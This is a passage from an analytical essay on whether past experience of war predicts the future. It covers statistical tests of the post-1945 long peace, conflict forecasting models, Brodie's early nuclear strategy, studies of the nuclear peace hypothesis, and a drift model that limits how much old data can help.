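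The 62 per cent figure is high, however, because it counts peaceful stretches anywhere in the record. If someone had an independent reason to single out 1940, only the last 64 years would matter. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, those last 64 would have contained five or fewer about one time in ten. That is more suggestive of a real change, but it still misses the usual standard of one in twenty. It's also doubtful that the date was chosen independently, because a count that starts just after the deadliest war on the list broke out is likely to look peaceful.

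Clauset also asked how long the peace would have to last before it could be told apart from chance. He extended the simulations past 2003 and compared them with a future in which large wars kept occurring at the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years. That future became more peaceful than 95 per cent of the simulations only after about 100 more years. A future with no large wars at all after 2003 would reach that point only a few decades sooner.

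Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar view from their longer list. The average wait between wars with at least 5 million casualties was 93 years, and for wars with at least 10 million it was 136. (Their 2015 paper gives 133 for the second figure.) If wars with at least 5 million casualties arrive at random once every 93 years on average, slightly more than half of the gaps between them will last at least sixty years. They conclude that "we cannot say" whether violence has changed. In the same paper they call the long-peace thesis "statistically invalid", which is fair if it means that nobody has proved a decline, but their figures don't show that there was no decline.

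### Searching the record for breaks

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, got a different result without assuming any dates in advance. They listed the wars by starting date and had a computer search for the best places to cut the list into segments. Each segment gets a score, which is low if one distribution of war sizes describes it well. Extra cuts always improve the fit, so the method adds a penalty for them. It minimises ΣC(segment) + f(m), where C is a segment's score and f(m) is the penalty for m cuts. The method keeps a cut only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

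They ran the search with two kinds of penalty and trusted a break most when it appeared with both, because one of the penalties tends to produce many false breaks in data that have none. Across two databases and several ways of presenting the numbers, they found breaks at around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and in 1994. Conflicts fought without any state taking part showed no break, which is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't find one in everything.

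The estimated dates of breaks are rough. When Fagan and colleagues tested the best method on 600 simulated wars with one known break, only about a third of the estimated breaks fell within eight wars of the true one. Eight wars is roughly three years of the real record.

Breaks near 1910 and 1950 show that the period of the world wars differed from what came before and after, but not that the world after 1950 was more peaceful than the world before 1910. In Clauset's counts, a large war began every 12.8 years after 1940 and every 10.1 years before 1914, a small difference given how few wars there were. Much of the apparent fall in war since 1945 comes from comparing the years since then with an exceptionally violent generation. Expectations formed in 1900 about how often large wars begin might have looked badly wrong in 1930 and about right again in 1980.

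### Why the same wars give different answers

Part of the disagreement is over the null hypothesis. Clauset assumes no change and drops that assumption only if the record makes it very unlikely. Fagan and colleagues accept any break that improves the fit by enough, so they need less evidence to conclude that something changed. Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat objected that a finding of no change requires a direct comparison of the periods just before and after the Second World War. Fagan and colleagues report that researchers who compared the wars before and after 1945 or 1950 found a change under some definitions of a large war. Another researcher, who allowed for only one break, placed it in 1965.

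The studies also measure different things. Clauset looks only at wars between states, while Fagan and colleagues include civil and colonial wars. Fagan's team searches for changes using the order and size of wars but not the gaps between them, so it would miss a change that made wars rarer without making them smaller. For the Second World War, Clauset uses a figure of 16.6 million battle deaths, while Cirillo and Taleb, who include civilians, put the death toll at about 73 million. The difference is even greater for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which is commonly said to have killed 20 million people. Correlates of War, a standard database used by both Clauset and Fagan's team, records about 111,000 battle deaths for the rebellion's later phase and none for the earlier one, where the number is unknown.

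None of these studies covers who wins. The number and size of wars could have stayed the same for two centuries while the stronger side's chance of winning fell by almost half, so even convincing evidence of that stability would not show that an old lesson about how to win still holds.

Scaling by population can also change the answer. Pinker counts deaths as a share of everyone alive at the time, which makes old wars look bigger. He puts the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 36 million deaths, equivalent to about 430 million in today's population. Cirillo and Taleb think the actual toll may have been 13 million. When they scale their own list this way, the average waits fall from 93 and 136 years to 34 and 52. Fagan and colleagues find that scaling the Correlates of War data adds possible breaks in 1883 and 1994 but makes them less confident in the breaks overall.

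Clauset objects that scaling a war's deaths by world population amounts to assuming that if Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would become more violent. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain what causes wars. But scaled figures are better for estimating one person's risk of dying in battle, which can fall while the number of deaths stays the same. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) examines this risk.

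Finally, researchers differ over whether to use what they already know about the dates. In *Pi-Change*, Jacobs and Chen (2026) applied a method that lets researchers suggest where breaks are likely, and they suggested 1914 and 1939. The penalty for a break at time t is λS(t) + β, where β is the ordinary penalty, λ sets the size of an extra penalty, and S(t) is close to 0 near a suggested date and close to 1 far from any. The penalty therefore stays close to β around the suggested dates and is higher elsewhere. The method found breaks in 1913 and 1946 and dropped several others that an ordinary search had found.

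This supports the two main breaks less than it may seem to. Jacobs and Chen used the Correlates of War data and a search closely related to the one Fagan and colleagues used, so the agreement isn't independent. The world wars are also obvious dates to suggest largely because so many people died in them, and the method analyses those same deaths. A break in 1994 would have faced the full penalty simply because nobody had suggested it.

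### A forecasting model that lost its edge

If the odds change, a model that fits the past should get worse at predicting the future, and this can show up sooner than a change in the size of wars. In 2010 Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, which used data from 1955 to 2003 to test a model that predicted civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises two years ahead. They matched each of 117 crises with three countries in the same region that were stable at the time. For a crisis in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, they compared all four countries as they had been in 1967. With only four variables, the model distinguished the countries heading for crisis from the stable ones with over 80 per cent accuracy. The best predictor was the type of political regime.

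In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) retested the model and found that its predictive power had varied substantially over time, peaking in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone's team had used to check it on fresh data. It did relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which hit autocracies, were not enough to explain the decline. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

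Chance may have contributed here too. Goldstone and colleagues compared many candidate models and chose partly by accuracy. A model chosen this way has probably had some luck, and would tend to do worse afterwards even if the world stayed the same. Only 17 new crises began between 1995 and 2003. If a decade has 20 crises, a model that catches 80 per cent of them catches just three more than one that catches 65 per cent. Still, Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, so the decline was not peculiar to one model.

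Accuracy alone can make a forecast look better than it is. Crises began in 1.9 per cent of the observations in Goldstone's data, where each observation is one country in one year. Someone who always predicted that nothing would change would have been right 98 per cent of the time and missed every crisis. In 1,000 observations, a model that caught 80 per cent of crises and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of stable cases would catch about 15 of the 19 crises and raise 196 false alarms. That could still be useful to a government that wants a list of countries to watch, but most countries on the list would stay stable.

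A no-change guess is harder to beat when the task is to predict where fighting will occur, because wars tend to continue where they already are. In *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, published in 2013, Håvard Hegre and colleagues used data from 1970 to 2000 to predict conflict in 2007–09. They identified 79 per cent of conflicts and raised false alarms in 8.5 per cent of peaceful cases. Their model was one of those whose later performance disappointed Bowlsby and colleagues, yet *Can We Predict Civil War?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, concluded that it had been possible in 2009 to predict civil wars. Both judgements may be right, because a model can do well overall by expecting current wars to continue and still miss many new ones.

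Newer forecasts have the same weakness. Like other systems, the models in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) were better at predicting where people would die in conflict than when. They gave zero as the most likely number of deaths for all but the most violent places. Guessing that nothing will change also gets many of the locations right, so these forecasts seem to add least on timing, where that guess is weakest. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) limits its forecasts to six months, on the grounds that a year is probably too far ahead for the patterns it uses. Researchers have become more careful about comparing forecasts with benchmarks. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that scores forecasts of conflict deaths against benchmark models and requires entrants to state their uncertainty.

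### Acting before the proof arrives

Clauset accepts that the odds of war may have changed after 1945, but argues that the change can't have been dramatic. His data are consistent with quite a large one, though. Suppose that in 1940 the true rate of large wars halved, from the 1823–1939 average of one every 6.2 years to one every 12.4. Even an analyst who knew the old rate exactly could reject it at the one-in-twenty standard only if there were four or fewer large wars in the next 64 years. At the new rate, that would happen only about 41 per cent of the time. The test would probably miss the change, so the lesson that a large war comes along every six years could be wrong for a lifetime without the test detecting it.

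A steady total can also hide changes that cancel out. Clauset suggests that wars may have become more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia while becoming rarer among the European powers. In that case, a European diplomat's lessons from 1910 could have expired while the worldwide figures looked the same.

So a failure to detect change is poor evidence that an old lesson still holds, especially when the events are rare. But Buckle was wrong to discard old lessons just because the recent past looked different. People need some other reason to think the odds have changed, such as a new weapon or institution that would plausibly alter what leaders do. In an interview, Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset said it would take 100 to 140 years to tell whether the long peace is a real change, though a model that also accounted for where wars were fought, who fought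 them and why might shorten the wait.

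## Did nuclear weapons make earlier experience of war irrelevant?

A new weapon can give people reason to expect different odds long before the statistics on wars show a change. The atomic bomb is the clearest case. On 6 August 1945 a single aircraft destroyed about two-thirds of Hiroshima, and nearly everyone whose job was to think about war soon saw that something fundamental had happened. No other suspected break in the history of war has such an exact date, so the bomb is the best available test of how a sudden change affects old lessons. Lessons about how to win an all-out war between great powers seem to have lost most of their value, while many lessons about how great powers compete stayed useful.

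### From winning wars to averting them

The classic argument for a break with earlier experience is Bernard Brodie's *Implications for Military Policy* (1946). Brodie, an American scholar known for his work on naval strategy, pointed out that ordinary explosives and incendiaries could already destroy a city, and that the main effect of the atomic bomb was to shorten the time this took. Bombing in the Second World War took years, which left time for armies and navies to fight their campaigns and for countries with large industries to turn them over to making arms. Atomic bombs could do the same damage in days. Air defences would not help much, because a country that shot down nine out of ten attacking planes would still lose its cities.

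J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. He argued that no victory would be worth the loss of the aggressor's own cities, and that even a good chance of retaliation would deter an attack. He therefore thought the most urgent task was to build a retaliatory force that could survive a surprise attack because it was spread over many remote sites and had its own communications. Brodie wrote that the American military had so far existed chiefly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them", and he saw almost no other use for it. He also told officers to be ready to dismiss their hard-won experience of the recent war as "possibly irrelevant".

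In the terms used earlier, Brodie was describing a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome in a given situation. The side with more factories and raw materials had won both world wars. In a nuclear war it would have no time to use them, so that advantage would no longer lead to victory.

Yet Brodie still relied on the experience he told officers to doubt. He used the air battles of 1939–45 as evidence that some bombers would always get through. The Allies had dropped thousands of tons of bombs on the launching sites of Germany's V-1 and V-2 missiles without putting them permanently out of action, and he inferred that an attacker could not count on destroying an enemy's means of retaliation from the air.

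His essay appeared in *The Absolute Weapon*, by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), and Frederick Dunn's introduction has the same tension. Dunn wrote that the ordinary tools of political analysis had produced disappointingly little when scholars first applied them to the bomb. But he judged the prospects for a treaty on atomic weapons from 5,000 years of treaties, starting with a boundary settlement between two Mesopotamian kings in about 3000 BC. States had mostly kept their promises, but promises affecting their security came under the most strain. States would want a safeguard against cheating, like the hostages the Greeks exchanged. This old lesson survived because the bomb made cheating more tempting but didn't change why people cheat or ask for guarantees.

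### A theory of air power, just too late

Brodie returned to the subject at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War* (1957), he rejected the common comparison with gunpowder. European soldiers first used gunpowder in the early fourteenth century, and it caused so little excitement that nobody recorded the occasion. Guns first played a major part in a siege a hundred years later, at Orléans, and even there Joan of Arc was wounded by an arrow. Modern firearms took another four centuries to arrive. The change was so gradual that commanders had plenty of time to adjust.

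He trusted old examples more than Clausewitz did. Until the First World War, he thought, a strategist could learn from campaigns as far back as antiquity, because methods changed slowly and a thoughtful reader could allow for the differences. Air power was harder to study because there had been too little of it before 1939. The Second World War supplied experience that was "sufficient in bulk and variety" for someone to write a proper theory of air strategy, as the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan had done for sea power. Then the atomic bomb "came and changed everything", ending the kind of war on which that theory would have been based.

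Allied planners in the Second World War had learned a good deal about which industries to bomb and in what order. This knowledge still seemed useful after the first atomic bombs, though it needed much revision, because those bombs were limited in power. In November 1952 the United States tested a thermonuclear device with a force of more than five million tons of TNT, roughly 250 times that of a standard atomic bomb. One such weapon near the centre of a city would destroy all of its industries at once, and Brodie noted that 54 metropolitan areas held over 60 per cent of American industrial capital. So the lessons about which industries to hit first lost most of their use about seven years after the first atomic bombs.

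### Reasoning without cases

Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so the strategists of the 1950s and 1960s relied on theory. Herman Kahn, one of the best known of them, argued in 1965 that nuclear war was so far from experience that historical analogies were hard to use, and that many doctrines would have to rest on abstract analysis. Officers with combat experience sometimes objected to taking advice from civilians. Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst at the Pentagon, replied to one of them, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have" (Michaels 2024, *Politically unthinkable*).

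The core of deterrence theory depends very little on history. Suppose an attacker would gain G if the victim failed to retaliate and would lose L if it did, and let r be the chance of retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − r)G is greater than rL. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, r must be below about 1 per cent for an attack to be worthwhile. This is why Brodie could claim that retaliation didn't have to be certain.

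The inequality doesn't cover how leaders estimate r, or whether they calculate at all when they are frightened and short of time. Theorists who accepted the same logic therefore recommended opposite policies, as Steward (2017) explains in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*. Kahn wanted the United States to build defences and be able to prevail in a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling thought mutual vulnerability was safer, because a country that started to build defences might provoke its rival to strike before they were finished. Steward considers the dispute impossible to settle, which is probably true without evidence from a nuclear war.

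Planners used war games and scenarios as a substitute for experience. They imagined a sequence of events, worked out what each side's forces could do, and bought weapons accordingly. Michaels objects that most scenarios begin after a leader has decided to use nuclear weapons, and so omit the decision itself, which history suggests is the hardest part. No leader has made that decision since 1945. Many of the crisis games played by senior American figures also ended without nuclear use. Reid Pauly, whose study Michaels cites, found that the players feared retaliation, preferred conventional means, worried about their country's reputation or thought the president would oppose it.

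Michaels argues that the strategists chose the wrong reference class. No war between two nuclear-armed sides has involved the use of nuclear weapons, but many wars and crises have involved a nuclear state, among them Korea, Suez, Cuba, Vietnam and Ukraine. This wider set of cases is more useful for studying how leaders behave as they approach the decision whether to use nuclear weapons. It can't show what would happen after the first explosion, because no leader used them in any of those cases.

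### Wilson's case for experience

Wilson (2013), in *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons*, goes further and argues that Kahn's generation discarded useful evidence. Of the 68 Japanese cities that American bombers attacked in the summer of 1945, Hiroshima ranked second by civilians killed, sixth by area destroyed and seventeenth by the share of the city destroyed. Two days after the bombing, Japan's Supreme Council saw no need to meet about it. On 9 August, within six hours of hearing details of the Soviet invasion of Manchuria, the council met to discuss surrender. Wilson concludes that the Soviet attack ended the war and that belief in the bomb's special power to coerce rests on a misreading.

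Historians still argue about how much each shock contributed. But even if Wilson is right, Brodie's argument is unaffected, because it was about two countries that could each destroy the other in days. It did not depend on Japan, which Brodie himself described in 1946 as already beaten when the bombs fell and unable to retaliate.

Wilson also praises the early military planners, who had just fought a world war and expected the next one to be long. An American war plan of 1948 called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on some 70 Soviet cities. The planners thought this would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, and that the Soviet army would invade Europe anyway. In a 1955 speech, Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the US Navy, predicted that after the nuclear blows "tough people would carry on across the radioactive ashes". Wilson quotes the speech as a serious attempt to imagine a new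 situation. Brodie had quoted it in 1957 as an example of failing to think the matter through, since fleets and armies need ports, and the ports would be among the first targets. The 1948 plan was probably sound for the bombs of its time. Brodie's argument, though untested, was the better one by 1955, when both sides had thermonuclear weapons.

Wilson makes a stronger case when he lists occasions on which nuclear weapons failed to deter. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although none of the attackers had nuclear weapons. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the United States warned Iraq not to do three things, and many people understood the warning as a nuclear threat. Iraq did two of the three, setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells and firing missiles at Israel. President Kennedy blockaded Cuba in 1962 despite a risk of war that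 he later put at "between one in three and even".

These cases differ, however, because only Cuba was a direct confrontation between two nuclear powers. A country without nuclear weapons that seizes some islands may reasonably guess that nobody will destroy its cities over them. Ordinary military experience would have suggested this limit to deterrence, and the theorists should have said more about it. In Cuba, the danger didn't stop Kennedy from escalating, but it did make both leaders look hard for a way out.

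### Scoring the early predictions

Arms control veteran Michael Krepon concedes in *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) that Brodie got some things wrong but thinks nobody foresaw the nuclear future better. This seems fair on the main points. Brodie expected other powers to know how to make the bomb within five to ten years, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The nuclear powers did come to organise their forces around surviving a first strike. He also warned that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the crises that lead to war, and that an aggressor might exploit other countries' horror of war to make a series of small gains. The quick seizures of thinly populated territory that have outlasted large conquests closely resemble this strategy, though they could have other causes.

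Brodie's worst mistake was about the navy, his own speciality. He thought that sea power takes a long time to have its effect, and that in a war of a few days American naval supremacy might be redundant, apart from a few tasks such as guarding coasts. By the end of 1960 the United States was sending out submarines armed with nuclear missiles, and these became the hardest part of its retaliatory force to destroy. In 1946 Brodie had considered rockets with a range of thousands of miles a distant prospect. He was right that the ability to retaliate must survive an attack, and that principle lasted much longer than his application of it to the navy.

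He was also wrong that armed forces would have almost no useful purpose except to avert war. Four years later, American troops were fighting in Korea with conventional weapons and methods that veterans of 1945 would have recognised. His prediction that a nuclear war would open with hundreds or thousands of bombs remains untested.

In 1957 Brodie reviewed the previous decade's forecasts and found that almost none had been too extravagant, while the conservative ones had been hopelessly wrong. He meant the predictions that bombs would stay scarce, bulky and no more powerful than the one dropped on Nagasaki. He was right about the weapons, but conservative guesses about how states would behave did rather well. Governments kept making alliances and fighting limited wars, and no world government took control of the bomb.

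Another observation in the same paper fits this record better. Brodie noted that the people who fared best in past military revolutions were often inconsistent. They eagerly adopted the new weapon but stubbornly kept much of the old system, which protected them when a prediction proved wrong. Brilliant theorists who followed one assumption to its conclusion risked more if it was wrong. Brodie thought hedging this way had limits in the nuclear age because it had become so expensive, but the countries that kept conventional armies alongside their bombs had frequent use for those armies.

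### Why did the rivalry go on?

Political scientists later turned Brodie's insight into a general account of how nuclear powers should behave. In the introduction to *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Narang and colleagues), Caitlin Talmadge describes this "theory of the nuclear revolution" as the mainstream view for decades and associates it with Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser. Jervis gave the best-known version in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Gavin writes in *Book Review Roundtable* that Jervis did more than any other scholar to explain how nuclear weapons affect world politics.

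Jervis argues that once each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, neither can win a full-scale war, and extra weapons don't change that. This mutual vulnerability also makes each state safe from conquest, so it needs allies less and loses less if a rival gains a strategic province. The old reasons for arms races and territorial rivalry should therefore fade. If so, the lessons diplomats learned before 1914 about keeping pace with a rival's armaments should have stopped applying once both superpowers had secure arsenals.

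States didn't act as if nuclear weapons had made earlier experience of war irrelevant. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press ask why countries protected by nuclear weapons kept running arms races, seeking allies and competing for territory. The American stockpile passed 30,000 warheads in the 1960s, and the Soviet one reached about 40,000 in the 1980s, far more than either country needed to destroy the other's cities. According to a review from Air University Press, their explanation is that nuclear stalemate is hard to achieve and may not last, and that even while it lasts a country may struggle to deter a conventional attack. If a government fears that a rival may learn to find and destroy its missiles, it has good reason to build more, and the rival has good reason to keep trying to find them.

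Defenders of the theory can reply, as Jervis did, that leaders often misunderstood their own situation and that much of the arms race was a waste. That reply supports the theory as advice but not as a prediction, and someone deciding whether an old lesson still works needs a prediction. If the leaders of 1975 thought about arms races much as the leaders of 1910 had, the history of 1910 was a fair guide to what they would do, sensible or not. It was a poor guide to how their rivalry would end, because the superpowers never fought each other directly on any large scale.

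Later work gives some support to each side. In *Survivability not superiority*, Higgins and colleagues found no good evidence that having more nuclear weapons helps a state get its way in a crisis, but they found that states with a secure ability to retaliate tend to win. Brodie and Jervis would expect this, though Higgins and colleagues warn that there are too few crises for strong conclusions. On the other side, in Schram's mathematical model in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the risk of accidental nuclear escalation can mean that a state needs larger conventional forces to deter its enemy. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a nuclear power can still coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory. The coercing state has to win while holding back enough to avoid nuclear escalation, and since restraint makes winning harder, the opportunities should be rare.

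### Counting wars between nuclear powers

Steward calculates that nuclear-armed states have made up 3.75 per cent of the world's countries on average since 1946 but have taken part in 19.8 per cent of its wars. Only one of those wars had nuclear states on opposite sides, the Kargil War of 1999, in which India and Pakistan fought over mountain positions in Kashmir. Morris, in a monograph for the US Army's staff college, identifies only one other direct conflict between nuclear states, the border fighting between China and the Soviet Union in 1969.

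Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tried to measure the effect of nuclear weapons on war by comparing pairs of states, with each pair in each year as one observation. He found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons and rise when only one does. He estimated that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. Steward gives the uncertainty range as 893,000 to 8.5 million.

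No plausible amount of history could support a number like that, which results from a flaw in the method. Rauchhaus's data contained no war between two nuclear states. Fitting a standard statistical model means finding the multiplier that best matches the data, and when one group has no wars, the best multiplier is zero. The software tries smaller and smaller values, each fitting slightly better than the last, until it stops at a tiny number that means very little. Statisticians call this problem separation.

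Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used a method that penalises extreme estimates and so gives a finite answer. They found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. Steward reports their estimates with and without Kargil, which killed roughly 1,000 soldiers and so sits right at the usual threshold for a war:

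| How Kargil is coded | Odds of war for a non-nuclear pair, relative to a nuclear pair | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Not a war | 1.61 | 0.09 to 30.1 |
| A war | 0.47 | 0.08 to 2.99 |

If Kargil isn't counted as a war, nuclear weapons appear to make war somewhat less likely. If it is, they appear to double the odds. According to Steward, whether it counts depends on about 100 battlefield deaths. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect, but the range without Kargil also includes a thirtyfold reduction. Bell and Miller's result therefore mostly shows how little can be learned from the data, and is no evidence that nuclear weapons make no difference.

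War between any two given states is so rare that nuclear states could go decades without fighting one another even if the weapons had no effect. In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) count 44 pairs of nuclear states from 1954 to 2010, which supply 1,115 yearly observations. Suppose an ordinary pair of states has a 1 in 5,000 chance of going to war in a given year. If nuclear weapons did not change that chance, 1,115 observations would contain no war about 80 per cent of the time.

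The comparison group is also poor. Bailo and Goldsmith list 13,813 pairs of countries without nuclear weapons, most of which, like Tanzania and Turkey, would never fight anyway. Many of the nuclear pairs are just as uninformative. Britain and France, for example, are at peace for reasons other than deterring each other. India and Pakistan account for only 2 per cent of the nuclear observations but about a quarter of the conflict in them, measured on the paper's severity scale, so a pooled estimate for "nuclear powers" depends heavily on one unusual rivalry.

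Several researchers have studied conflicts short of full-scale war, which provide more cases, to test the stability–instability paradox. This is the idea that two states which feel safe from nuclear war will be freer to fight smaller ones. Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) sets out the logic in a formal model, in which a temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Rauchhaus's results supported the paradox, but Bell and Miller's did not. Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict when only one side has the bomb, which they attributed to nuclear states widening their ambitions. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), a reanalysis, found that this result depended on pooling all pairs of states, and reports instead that other states are less likely to pick fights with nuclear powers. Similarly, Beardsley and Asal's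 *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009) found that opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence in a crisis, although crises happen about as often as before.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to overcome the shortage of comparable cases by building artificial ones. They combined other pairs of states into a weighted mixture to estimate how India and Pakistan would have behaved without the bomb, then compared that estimate with what the two countries actually did. They did the same for China and India and for North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three cases fitted the paradox.

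Part of the confusion may come from counting only direct fighting. Atwell and Logan (2026) added indirect conflicts to the data in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in them. South Asia shows both kinds of behaviour. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) expects India and Pakistan to avoid all-out war over territory, but can't rule out further terrorist attacks, retaliation and escalation.

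A study published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a country's risk of being attacked grows as it gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons, because its rivals would rather settle their grievances by force while they still can. The risk falls sharply once the country has the weapons, though not below the risk for countries that never tried to get them. Thucydides saw a similar motive in Sparta, which he thought went to war because it feared the growth of Athenian power.

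The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Steward names three crises in which he thinks nuclear war was a serious danger: Cuba in 1962, the Middle East in 1973 and Kargil. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all three would still have been 73 per cent. By the one-in-twenty standard, avoiding it three times rules out only a risk above 63 per cent per crisis. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be about 46 per cent.

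### How much should the older cases count?

A forecaster estimating the chance of war between two great powers has to decide how to treat cases from before 1945. In *Destined for War* (2017), for example, the political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany since the 1990s. That makes 12 wars in 14 cases before 1945 and none in the two cases since.

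A simple way to turn such counts into a forecast is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every chance of war from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before looking at any cases. This amounts to adding one imaginary war and one imaginary peaceful case to the record. The estimated chance of war is then (12 + 1)/(16 + 2), or 72 per cent, using all 16 cases, and (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25 per cent, using only the two since 1945.

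Someone who thinks that 1945 changed the odds, but not completely, can count each older case as a fraction w of a recent one. The estimate becomes (12w + 1)/(14w + 4):

| Weight on each case before 1945 | Estimated chance of war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 72% |

The historical facts are the same in every row. A forecaster who discounts the older cases by 90 per cent thinks peace is more likely than war, while one who discounts them by half thinks war is nearly twice as likely as peace.

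The two recent outcomes give a little evidence about which weight is best, because some weights would have predicted them better than others. At full weight, the earlier cases imply only a 4 per cent chance that both would be peaceful. At a weight of one tenth the chance is 18 per cent, and at zero it is 33 per cent. That counts against treating 1945 as an ordinary year, but two cases can't distinguish a heavy discount from a total one. Even this much depends on the German case, which is a strange test of nuclear deterrence because Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own and is allied with both Britain and France. Without it, the evidence is hardly decisive, since the chance of a peaceful Cold War is 19 per cent at full weight and 50 per cent at zero.

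Another weakness of the list is that Allison counts the wars against Germany and Japan in the 1940s as two cases, though they were parts of the same world war. The low estimate of 25 per cent also depends heavily on the imaginary cases, which are two of the four used to calculate it. Adding half a case of each kind instead, another common choice, would give 17 per cent.

The weight given to pre-nuclear experience of war therefore has to depend mostly on an argument about causes. Anyone persuaded by Jervis that secure retaliation removes the main reason to fight should give that experience almost no weight for two nuclear powers, but could give it much more for two states without the bomb. Lieber and Press think that a nuclear stalemate can end, so they have reason to give it more weight for nuclear powers too.

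## Would more historical data solve the problem?

Two cases since 1945 are too few to show how much weight the older ones deserve. Historians could open more archives, and a computer could read every surviving battle report. How much this would help depends on whether the odds stayed the same over the period the records cover. If they did, adding cases can bring the error as close to zero as we like. If the odds drifted, old cases soon stop helping, and only a larger number of recent cases can reduce the error much further.

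### When the odds stay the same

Suppose an analyst wants to know the chance that a certain kind of raid succeeds. Each year's success rate, from about 25 raids, gives one estimate. If the true chance is near one half, the estimate will typically be off by 10 percentage points through luck alone, an error called noise.

If the true chance never changes, the analyst can average the readings, and those that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. The typical error of the average is the noise divided by the square root of the number of readings, or 10/√n. Four readings bring it down to 5 points, 100 to 1 point and 10,000 to a tenth of a point. Halving the error takes four times as many readings, but more readings keep reducing it. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) finds the same rate when the environment is stationary and adds a second term to the error when it isn't.

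### When the odds drift

If the true chance takes a random step up or down each year, typically of 1 point, we have what statisticians call the local-level model. *Expected Kullback-Leibler-based characterizations of score-driven updates* (2024) defines each reading as the true value plus noise, and each new true value as the last one plus a random step.

The calculation uses variances, which are squares of typical errors, because independent errors add up in that form. The noise of 10 points has a variance r of 100, and the yearly step of 1 point has a variance q of 1. Let P be the variance of the analyst's error just after this year's reading. Two things happen over the following year:

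1. The true chance moves, so the variance of the error rises to P + q.
2. A new reading arrives. The analyst combines it with the old estimate and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. With the best weights, the new variance satisfies 1/P<sub>new</sub> = 1/(P + q) + 1/r.

At first each reading removes more uncertainty than the drift adds. As the estimate improves, each reading removes less, until the two effects balance and P stops changing. Setting P<sub>new</sub> equal to P gives P² + qP − qr = 0, and the positive solution is

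P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

*CENTRY* (2026) uses models of this kind to monitor risks from AI systems. It gives a more general version of the formula and proves that the error settles at the same limit whatever the starting uncertainty.

With r = 100 and q = 1, P is about 9.5, so the typical error never falls below about 3.1 points (the square root of P), however long the record. An infinite record therefore gives the same accuracy as about 10.5 readings (100/9.5) of a chance that never moves. If the chance drifts by 10 points a year, the error settles at 7.9 points, and an infinite record gives the same accuracy as about 1.6 such readings.

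| Years of readings | Error with no drift | Error with drift of 1 point a year | Error with drift of 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 7.9 |

The model is crude because it lets a chance wander below 0 or above 100 per cent and ignores that real odds drift faster in some decades than in others. But if the noise and the steps follow bell curves, as the model assumes, no method can get below the floor on average with the same readings. A superhuman AI would face the same limit, though it might find other kinds of evidence that the analyst had missed.

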